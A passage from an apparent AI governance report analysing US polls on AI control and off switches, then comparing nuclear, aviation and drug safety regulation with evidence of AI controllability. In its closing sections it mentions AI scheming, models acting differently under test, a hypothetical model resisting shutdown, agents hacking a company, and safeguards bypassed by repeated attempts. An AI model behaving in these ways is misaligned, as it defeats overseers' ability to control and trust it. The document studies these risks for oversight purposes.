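Neither question mentioned a drawback, so respondents did not have to weigh one before agreeing. The AI Policy Institute explains that an off switch could mean controlling access to specialized chips, cutting off customers' access to a model, or disconnecting a data center from its power and network, but it did not ask voters which they meant. Some people who would support a switch that lets a company withdraw its own chatbot might be alarmed by one that lets the government shut down any data center. "Guaranteed" is also a strong word, because a developer can show that a system shut down in every test and still be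 unable to guarantee that it always will.

A related question was more obviously flawed because it combined two claims. Voters read that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI as it becomes more powerful and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, and 84% agreed. Voters who wanted Congress to look into the matter but doubted that the risk was serious could not say so.

The February poll gives some idea of how much these agree-or-disagree questions exaggerate support. Eighty-three percent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. The same people had also chosen between two short arguments, one calling for human control and a dependable off switch, and the other warning that mandatory oversight would slow progress and block useful systems. Seventy-seven percent chose human control and 11% chose more independence for AI. Support was only slightly lower when people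 had read a case against it, although the two questions were not identical and the second argument was unattractive, since few people would want AI to "run with more independence" for its own sake.

An off switch also addresses only part of what worries people, because a customer can use a model to plan a crime even when the developer has complete control of it. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

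### Differences between the parties

The table shows the AI Policy Institute's published results by party, in percentages.

| Condition | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch | 86 | 88 | 83 | 86 |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 82 | 84 | 83 | 79 |
| Required safeguards rather than no regulation | 78 | 82 | 77 | 74 |
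| Required safeguards rather than a ban | 66 | 64 | 69 | 66 |
| Required rather than voluntary review | 65 | 70 | 62 | 62 |
| A ban rather than no regulation | 63 | 73 | 56 | 60 |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | 55 | 55 | 49 | 60 |

The sample included only about 340 Republicans and 350 Democrats, so the five-point gap on the off switch could be chance even if the institute had selected them at random. The 17-point gap on a ban is too large for that. The institute calls the parties' differences "negligible" and says the widest was 11 points, on export controls, but by its own figures the gap on a ban was wider. It also headed a chart with the claim that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but the chart leaves out required review, at 62%, and government-led safety standards, at 61%.

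Democrats and Republicans agree on general principles of control but differ when a question proposes a ban or mentions other countries. In May, Fox News (2026) asked registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans chose to act alone. Republicans were more favorable to cooperation in the June poll, where 49% supported shared standards and 33% opposed them. Fox made people choose between cooperation and independence, and many Republicans value independence for other reasons.

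### Slowing down

In a September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was moving too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organization, conducted the survey using a probability-based panel.

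Other pollsters got similar results. YouGov (2026) found 65% saying "too quickly" in a poll that ended on June 1, and TechRadar reports 71% in another YouGov poll. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, six in ten registered voters said the *use* of AI was moving too quickly, which is a slightly different question. These results vary less, from 60% to 71%, than those for a ban.

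CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) cites a September poll which found that Americans want to slow AI development down but not stop it. Quinnipiac also found much more support for slowing down than for stopping. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other polls, because respondents rated each approach separately and could support several. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73%, so at least 37% of adults supported both that and a pause. "Regulation like software" was also more popular than the pause, although most software reaches customers without any safety review.

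### Falling behind China

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China, which opponents of strict rules often warn about. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them supported the stricter rules than opposed them. A March 2025 survey by the same firm had a similar result when the tradeoff was that American companies would become less competitive.

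In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). This is weaker evidence because hardly anyone opposes being careful, and Fox News did not tell voters that care would mean losing the country's lead. Change Research did tell voters that rules would "potentially" have this effect, but those who doubted it could choose rules without feeling they had given anything up.

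In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% thought it was important to stay ahead of China, though Claims Journal notes that the poll does not show how they would rank this against safety. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in an AP-NORC survey from the same week, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Respondents could have rated all three goals as equally important, so the gap suggests that human control matters more to them.

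### Definitions, sponsors and panels

A pollster who asks about superhuman AI has to explain it, because many people would otherwise picture a chatbot, but the explanation can influence the answer. Bryson Gillette told respondents that superhuman AI might "outmaneuver human organizations" and improve itself, and that it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published results, respondents also considered human extinction as a reason not to build superhuman AI just before they said whether anyone should. Their answers may show what people would think after hearing about the subject rather than what most Americans think now. The informed opinion could be more relevant to a decision about the future, provided the information was fair.

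The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute, which sponsored the most detailed polls, are not neutral about AI policy. But polls by Quinnipiac, AP-NORC, CBS and Fox, which do not campaign on AI, also show large majorities for safety standards, human control or a slower pace, so support for these measures does not depend on who asked. Independent pollsters have not repeated the exact question on waiting for proof of control, and Quinnipiac's closest equivalent got 30% support.

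Both sponsors' 2026 polls used web panels, and the AI Policy Institute confirms that its respondents had volunteered. The institute kept people who failed attention checks but gave them less weight. To test its method, it had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. This is reassuring about the institute's fieldwork, but YouGov also relies on volunteers, so both could share the same errors. Opt-in samples were off by about six points on average in Pew's comparison. An error of that size would not reverse a 66% to 21% result, though it matters for smaller groups.

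Results for young adults are especially uncertain. In the June poll, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. AP-NORC instead found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The two surveys asked different questions, and one covered likely voters while the other covered all adults. Until more polls agree, there is little basis for saying young adults will accept weaker conditions.

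Nearly all of this evidence is American, which is a problem for a condition as broad as public buy-in. In the Australian survey of AI risks, 80% supported delaying advanced AI for ten years to make a catastrophe less likely, so Americans are not alone in preferring to wait. The same may not be true in countries such as Singapore, where people trust their government far more to regulate AI.

### The conditions that survive

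Support for human control holds up best when the question is reworded. At least three-quarters of Americans supported it when they rated it alone, when they compared it with the government's other priorities, and when they read an argument against it. Support for required safety standards holds up nearly as well, with majorities in both parties and in polls that mention delay. A smaller but steady majority supports a slower pace.

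Most people abandon a ban on systems more advanced than today's when they can have safeguards instead. Cooperation with other countries loses its Republican support when the alternative is acting independently. Most people accept waiting for proof of control before building AI that would far exceed humans, but they may not accept waiting before building the next model. Nobody has asked them what proof they would believe.

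The unpopularity of a ban offers developers little reassurance. The voters who rejected it chose safeguards that would keep AI from evading human control. If companies cannot provide those safeguards, many of these voters would prefer a ban to no rules.

### How much people care

People can hold strong opinions about AI without voting on them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* carried out around the beginning of June 2026. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 25% expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves roughly 2% who expected extinction and did put it there. People who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than anyone else to make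 AI a priority.

People who didn't choose AI may still worry about it, because the question allowed only two issues and someone struggling to pay the rent may put prices and health care first. Some may also think their vote would make no difference. In Bryson Gillette's survey, about half of adults expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, whatever the public wanted.

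AI may have become a more important issue since then. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74% expected it to become a bigger political issue. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Claims Journal reports that by the autumn many candidates from both parties were campaigning against the expansion of AI. They were responding to electricity prices, data centers and jobs as well as to fears about control, so a vote for one of them did not necessarily show support for an off switch.

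## How nuclear power, aviation and medicines show that they are safe

Some hazardous industries already have the kind of compulsory safety checks that most American voters want for AI. A company must convince a regulator that a nuclear reactor, airliner or drug is safe before it can run or sell it. Nuclear operators rely heavily on calculation, aircraft makers on design rules, and drug companies on experiments with patients.

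### America's nuclear safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors in the United States. A 1954 law requires "adequate protection" of the public, but Congress did not define the term. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, explains that regulators at first made companies prepare for certain hypothetical accidents, using pessimistic assumptions about each. They did not calculate how likely the accidents were, because nobody had a method until 1975. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, two inquiries urged the commission to explain its aims, and in 1986 it adopted two goals: living near a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to a person's life or health, and nuclear power should be about as safe as the practical alternatives, or safer.

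The commission also gave two numbers for judging whether plants meet these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans dies in an accident each year, so the first limit comes to about 1 in 2 million a year. Nobody can observe a risk that small at a single plant, so engineers calculate the chance of earlier steps toward a disaster. The commission proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Its independent advisory committee recommended that a core melt should happen less than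 once in 10,000 reactor-years.

Figures like these help the commission judge whether its detailed rules on design, construction and operation are strict enough. A company gets its license by following those rules. In 1990 the commission told its staff not to use the figures as licensing requirements, because the calculations were too uncertain, and NRC staff have since written that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation". Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of AI with other high-risk industries, however, describes such figures as requirements that American operators must meet.

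Experience provides only a rough check on these numbers, and there is far too little of it to check a rate of one in a million. The world's nuclear power plants have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactors have had major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one accident per 7,000 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. The five were older designs, and most were never subject to the American goals, so newer reactors may well do better.

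### How to calculate the risk of an accident

Probabilistic risk assessment became available in 1975. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each event, they work out which safety systems would have to fail before the reactor core was damaged, and use tests and operating records to estimate how often each system fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage, then add the results. A fuller assessment also estimates how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

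Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100 (these numbers are invented). If the generators fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000, so the plant will lose all power about once in 200,000 years. But if one time in 1,000 something disables both at once, such as a flood in the room they share, the plant will lose all power about once in 18,000 years, or 11 times as often. At Fukushima, the tsunami that followed an earthquake flooded most of the emergency generators.

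The largest errors often come from things the engineers leave out. The commission's advisers warned in 1987 that the analysis is inevitably incomplete and that nobody fully understands some of the physics of a severe accident. They still thought regulators would make better decisions with the calculations than without them. The method is probably most useful for finding weaknesses. In the invented example, an engineer doesn't need to know the exact risk of a flood to see that the generators belong in separate rooms.

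### Britain's limits and the safety case

British regulators set limits on the risk to any one person. They began doing so after a public inquiry into a new power station, Sizewell B, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (HSE, 1988, revised 1992) explains how HSE chose the limits.

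Britain's Health and Safety Executive based its limits on the yearly risk of death that British workers already faced. Few large groups of workers, even in dangerous jobs such as coal mining, had more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at work each year, so it made that the limit for workers. It decided that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter and set it at 1 in 10,000, about the same as the risk of dying in a traffic accident at the time. It considered a risk below 1 in a million, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, broadly acceptable. After a public inquiry, it adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear power stations.

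These limits have the same weakness as Starr's results, since a miner may take a dangerous job only because there is no other work nearby. The factor of ten was also a judgment rather than a measurement.

Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under British case law, it must adopt a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a measure would prevent harm worth £100,000, an operator would probably have to adopt it at a cost of £150,000 but could refuse it at £5 million. No law defines where between those two figures the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

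The operator of a nuclear plant argues that the plant is safe in a document called a safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) decides whether the case is adequate. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, describes what its inspectors should look for. The operator should state weaknesses and uncertainties as well as strengths. It should also show that the plant has several independent barriers, so that if one fails the next can still prevent or limit an accident. ONR warns that a safety case does not make a plant safe unless the operator does what the case requires.

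The operator must keep the safety case up to date after the plant opens and carry out a full review at regular intervals. An older plant that exceeds a risk limit may keep running only if the operator cannot reasonably reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to reduce it later. Otherwise inspectors should consider shutting it down.

ONR also considers it unacceptable for any one site to have a risk above 1 in 100,000 a year of an accident that would kill 100 people or more. The superforecasters' estimate of a 2.13% chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe, which would kill at least a tenth of humanity, averages about 1 in 3,500 a year. That is 28 times ONR's limit for a disaster millions of times smaller, although the limit applies to a single site rather than a whole technology. ONR tells inspectors not to accept an argument that relies only on averaging a risk over a long period, so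 it would probably not accept this one.

### Changing the nuclear standards

Governments can change regulators' limits, even though these can look like scientific findings. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the British government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. In its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the government agreed that the industry had become too cautious. It plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law and wants shorter safety cases that operators write for their own use.

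The government's main example of excessive caution is ONR's target for the radiation dose that nuclear sites give the public, 0.02 millisieverts a year. This is less than 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts that the average person in Britain receives each year from all sources. But HSE's risk estimates for workers imply that the target dose carries about a 1 in a million annual risk of death, the level HSE called broadly acceptable in 1988. The government says it is not revising HSE's framework. The disagreement is about how much money to spend on reducing risks that are already near that level.

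Progress on overhauling nuclear regulation has been slow. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that a think tank found significant progress on only 10 of the review's 47 recommendations, with some definitions of risk over 90 days late. *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that the Office for Nuclear Regulation expected to publish its final principles in December 2026.

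The United States is also relaxing its approach. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reports that the NRC has proposed dropping a 50-year-old rule that operators must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, although the legal dose limits would stay. In November 2026 the commission also narrowed its advisory committee's work to new designs and other issues that matter most for safety, partly to meet faster licensing deadlines (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Its chairman said this would focus the committee's expertise where it matters most, but it also means that independent experts will spend less time on designs that seem familiar.

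### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Airline safety, which most Australians want AI to match, depends much less on calculated risks. Under the rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a failure that would probably destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", and no single fault may cause it, however unlikely that fault is. In their guidance, the agencies interpret "extremely improbable" as no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

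EASA's guidance explains where the number comes from:

1. When regulators devised the standard, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which is one in 10 million hours.
3. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each one can happen only once in a billion hours.

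EASA admits that the figure of 100 was arbitrary. The target also applies to each type of failure separately, so it does not mean that an airliner will crash only once in a billion hours. Pilots, weather and maintenance cause accidents too.

No manufacturer could prove by test flights alone that a failure is this rare. If a system fails at a rate *p* per hour, the probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is about

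*e*^(−*pn*)

If a system fails at a rate of *p* per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without a failure falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n* per hour. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, an aircraft manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to reach that total, and the test flights for a new airliner usually add up to a few thousand hours.

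Manufacturers can get around this for some equipment by measuring how often individual parts fail and combining the results, much as nuclear engineers do. Otherwise they rely on detailed design rules. In the United States, an airliner's structure must hold for at least three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. The manufacturer of an airliner with more than 44 seats must also show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits. Regulators based many of these rules on past accidents.

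Software needs a different approach because it does not wear out like a metal part and an error in it may stay hidden until an unusual combination of events exposes it. Regulators therefore check how carefully the manufacturer developed it. Under the industry standard that the FAA recognizes, software must meet 71 objectives if its failure could be catastrophic and 26 if its failure would be minor. Developers have to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, test every decision in the code, and have someone else check much of the work. These steps make errors less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

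Once an airliner is in service, its manufacturer must report certain dangerous failures to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of confirming them. The FAA can then order every owner to inspect or repair the aircraft, or ground the fleet. After a serious accident, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates the cause and recommends changes. It cannot enforce them, but the government must respond within 90 days. International rules say that investigators should aim to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, which gives pilots and engineers less reason to hide their mistakes.

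### How the checks failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so the company added software called MCAS to push the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

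The rule against catastrophic single faults should have prevented this design, but it applies only to failures that the manufacturer rates as catastrophic. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps lower, assuming that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. During development, Boeing had also increased how far the software could move the tail surface each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

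An outside reviewer might have questioned the rating. But the FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The practice is decades old, and these employees often know the aircraft better than government staff. In 2019, a panel of American and foreign aviation officials concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA.

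The FAA also responded slowly to the first crash. Its staff estimated in December 2018 that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash happened three months later, and the FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

Delegation was only part of the failure, since a government engineer could have accepted the same mistaken rating. But Boeing was under commercial pressure to finish the aircraft quickly and avoid extra pilot training, and its employees had more to lose by objecting than a government engineer. The MAX was also a new version of an aircraft that airlines had flown since the 1960s, and regulators who examine new designs most closely could easily miss a fault like this one.

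### Testing medicines on people

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States. Since 1962, a company has had to prove not only that a drug is safe but also that it works. Congress added the second requirement after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe had taken for nausea, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the results and its plan for human trials to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. The table shows the FDA's approximate figures for the three phases of trials that follow.

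| Phase | People | Main purpose | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Find a safe dose | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether the drug works, and look for side effects | 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | Confirm that it works, and look for less common side effects | 25–30% |

By these figures, only 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. Companies test a drug on more people at each phase so that a dangerous drug harms as few as possible. In later trials they usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment, so they can tell the effects of the drug from the course of the disease.

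The FDA has no general limit on deaths like Britain's limit for nuclear plants. Its staff examine the company's data and judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular group of patients. A side effect that kills 1 patient in 1,000 might be tolerable in a cancer drug but not in a headache pill. The FDA even approved thalidomide, which other countries had withdrawn, for a painful complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006, with strict controls to keep pregnant women from taking it.

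Trials often miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the same formula that applies to flight hours. At that rate, about 1,000 in a million patients would have the reaction. Companies must therefore keep collecting reports after approval and tell the FDA within 15 days about any side effect that is serious and unexpected. The agency can add warnings, restrict who may receive the drug, or seek its withdrawal.

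This system works best for unusual reactions, because a doctor who sees one is likely to suspect the drug. It is worse at detecting an increase in something common. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 and tens of millions of people took it. Most doctors who treated heart attacks in these patients would have had no reason to blame a painkiller. In 2004 a trial testing the drug for a different use found that 46 of 1,287 patients taking it had suffered heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. Merck, the manufacturer, then withdrew it.

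### What the three have in common, and what AI may lack

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | NRC (US), ONR (Britain) | FAA (US), EASA (Europe) | FDA (US) |
| Main numerical standard | No more than 0.1% added to other risks of death (US goal); 1 in 10,000 a year for any member of the public (British limit) | One in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure | No general limit; benefits must outweigh risks |
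| Main evidence | Design rules, risk calculations and, in Britain, a safety case | Design rules, controlled development and tests of parts | Trials on patients |
| After approval | Inspections and updated safety analysis | Failure reports, accident investigations and compulsory repairs | Side-effect reports, new warnings and withdrawals |

In all three industries, a public body decides how much risk is acceptable, and the developer must show that its product meets the standard. Behrens and Özcan found the same arrangement in the food industry. Companies must also report serious incidents, so regulators can correct some of their mistakes. By contrast, Behrens and Özcan write that AI developers mostly regulate themselves and that many of their commitments are voluntary.

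No regulator relies on a single kind of evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine calculated probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. The rule that no single fault may destroy an airliner is such a guarantee because it applies even if the manufacturer calculates that the fault will almost never happen.

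These methods depend on conditions that AI may not meet. An airliner's design stays much the same for years, and the manufacturer needs approval for major changes. AI developers release new models every few months, and the same model can behave differently when a customer connects it to new tools. A nuclear engineer can list a plant's pumps and valves and look up how each kind has failed before. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no such blueprint of how a model works. AI systems with dangerous abilities also have little track record in ordinary use, and one model's record may be of little use in judging the next.

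Medicines offer a more hopeful comparison, because regulators approve some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, provided that enough patients recover in a careful trial. But doctors can start with a few volunteers and stop if something goes wrong, and a bad reaction usually harms only the patient. Operators may be unable to stop a trial of an AI system that escapes their control. Some AI models may also act differently when they are being tested, which drugs do not.

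### Burying nuclear waste in Finland and Nevada

A project can pass its safety review and still fail because people do not want it. Finland and the United States both planned to bury used nuclear fuel deep underground, where it must stay isolated for many thousands of years.

Finnish law gives the local council a veto over any nuclear facility. Posiva, a company owned by Finland's nuclear operators, studied four sites for a nuclear waste repository and chose Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. The nuclear safety authority found no obstacle to the plan in its preliminary assessment. Eurajoki's council voted in favor by 20 to 7 in January 2000, and Parliament approved the plan by 159 to 3 in 2001. Posiva received a construction license in 2015 and has since built much of the repository.

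In the United States, Congress initially planned to compare several sites for a nuclear waste repository. In 1987 it ordered the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants, and many people there called the law the "Screw Nevada" bill. Nevada's governor formally objected in 2002, as the law allowed, but Congress overruled him. The state kept fighting the project in court and in Congress. The Obama administration stopped it in 2010, after the government had spent billions of dollars on the site.

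NRC staff nevertheless finished their review. In January 2015 they concluded that the design met the commission's safety requirements for the million years after closure. They still recommended against approving construction, because the Department of Energy lacked the necessary land and water rights and the environmental review was incomplete. Nevada, which opposed the repository, controlled the water and had refused to grant the rights.

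Finland's success probably had several causes besides the veto. Eurajoki had hosted two reactors since around 1980, and many of its residents worked at them or knew someone who did. The municipality also collects property tax from the nuclear companies. The two candidate municipalities that already had reactors were more welcoming than the two without. Finns also tend to trust their authorities. Still, the veto meant that Posiva had to persuade a council that was free to refuse, whereas Congress could override Nevada's objection.

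### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

In the summer of 2003, the British government held a public debate called *GM Nation?* on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. The debate included hundreds of local meetings, and about 37,000 people returned feedback forms. More than half of them never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and 86% were unhappy about eating GM food.

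The people who came to the meetings had chosen to take part, so the results exaggerate public opposition. A separate survey that summer found about 36% of the public against GM food, 13% in favor and 39% neither for nor against. The organizers had foreseen this problem and also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. They met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about the subject, and met again. As they learned more, they became more concerned about the risks, although they also saw more value in possible medical uses and benefits for poorer countries.

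A panel of scientists reported in July 2003 that the GM foods on sale posed a very low risk to human health. This did not answer many of the participants' concerns. Most of those who returned forms thought that companies were developing the crops for profit rather than the public good, and that farmers and consumers would gain little. Government economists partly agreed, concluding that the crops then available would benefit Britain only to a limited extent. Many participants also suspected that ministers had already made up their minds.

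In March 2004 the British government decided to allow one GM crop, a type of maize that in large field trials had done less harm to farmland wildlife than ordinary maize. It attached conditions, and within weeks the manufacturer, Bayer, abandoned the crop there because it no longer expected to make money from it.

### Objections that safety evidence cannot answer

*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* uses GM organisms as an example of a threat that people perceive but do not understand. That may describe some opponents, but not the 77 recruits, who grew more worried as they learned more. A person can accept the scientists' findings on health and still object to a crop that mainly benefits the company selling it. In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) argue that standard risk analysis leaves out some of what people care about, including who would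 suffer the harm and whether they had a say.

In 1988, HSE pointed out that a dam endangers the people just below it, while people farther away share the benefits. It wrote that decisions about whether a risk is tolerable are "not matters for experts alone" but also for those who have to live with the risk. Engineers can calculate how likely the dam is to burst, but that calculation does not settle whether it is fair to ask the people below to take that risk.

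Nevadans objected both to the unequal benefits and to how Congress had made the decision. Their state had no nuclear power plants, yet it was to take waste from the rest of the country. Compensation can sometimes reduce objections to unequal benefits, as tax revenue may have done in Eurajoki. It does less to reduce objections to how a decision was made, and people who feel a decision was forced on them may see the money as a bribe. Congress had offered Nevada up to $20 million a year to stop opposing the repository, and the state did not accept.

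People also want to know whether they can change their minds. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX, and Merck could take Vioxx off the market, though too late for those already harmed. Finland's government required that future generations be able to retrieve nuclear waste. GM crops are harder to withdraw because pollen can carry their genes into neighboring fields, which worried many people in the British debate. For advanced AI, reversing a decision might mean shutting down a system that many businesses depend on, or recalling a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

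## What evidence of control can be offered for advanced AI

The owners of an AI system that many businesses depend on need to know that its off switch works before they have to use it. A developer can offer them evidence ranging from a promise to a mathematical proof. Stronger evidence usually covers less. For example, a promise can cover everything the system will ever do, while a proof may cover one small part of its software.

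### Developers' statements

A developer's statement is weak evidence on its own, but it can be useful if it is precise. Outsiders could check "we will not release a model that ignores more than one stop command in 1,000" if the developer let them see the tests, whereas nobody can check "our model is safe". Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents called Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025. Several include if-then commitments, in which the company promises certain safeguards if a model turns out to have certain dangerous abilities.

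Each company sets the thresholds in its own framework. If it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, outsiders have no established way to check that decision before release. They also see little of what went wrong during training or in internal tests. A framework therefore shows what a company intends, and becomes evidence about control only when others can see whether the company followed the framework and whether it worked.

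### What tests can show

Some evaluations test what a model can do, such as copying itself to another computer, and others test what it tends to do, such as obeying a stop command. In red-teaming, evaluators act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. A single failure proves that the system can misbehave, but finding no failures is much weaker evidence that it won't, because the evaluators may have missed something. Bengio and colleagues note that red teams with little time or access often miss flaws, and that results depend on who is on the team and what tools the model has.

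A model that resists most individual attacks can still be easy to defeat with repeated attempts. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts get past a model's safeguards about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. The success rate over ten attempts has been falling slowly. These attacks matter for control because a successful attacker may be able to make an agent work for him instead of its operator.

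Developers also publish their own results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites one from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, which used a new training method to reduce "scheming" from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. This is a large improvement, but at a rate of 1%, agents would scheme in 10,000 of every million tasks. The real improvement would also be smaller than the measured one if the training had made the model better at recognizing tests.

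### How many clean trials are enough

If a model obeys *n* stop commands without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The same rule applies to test flights and drug trials. In the hypothetical shutdown test, where a model kept its computer on in 6 of 200 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Even if the model had passed all 200 trials, the rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

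| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 years |
| 1 in 30 million | 90 million | 171 years |

The last row shows the risk of dying on a single flight, which Noetel used in his comparison with AI. For a system that runs continuously, testers would need about 342,000 years of operation without a failure to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

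AI developers can test faster than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a system at once. A thousand copies could finish 90 million one-minute trials in about two months. The larger obstacle is that the rule also assumes the trials are independent and represent how people will use the system, and neither assumption is safe for general-purpose AI.

### Why AI tests break the assumptions

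To make trials representative, testers would have to pick them at random from a list of everything the system will face in use, and nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model. Testers could repeat one spreadsheet task ninety million times and still learn very little about an agent that manages servers. Small changes to a request can matter too. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards that failed when someone put a harmful request into the past tense or into a language that was rare in the training data.

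A test result applies only to the version of the model that the developer tested. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. If a model fails one trial in a million and the developer retrains it to fix the fault, the developer must start counting clean trials from zero again, because the retrained model is a new version.

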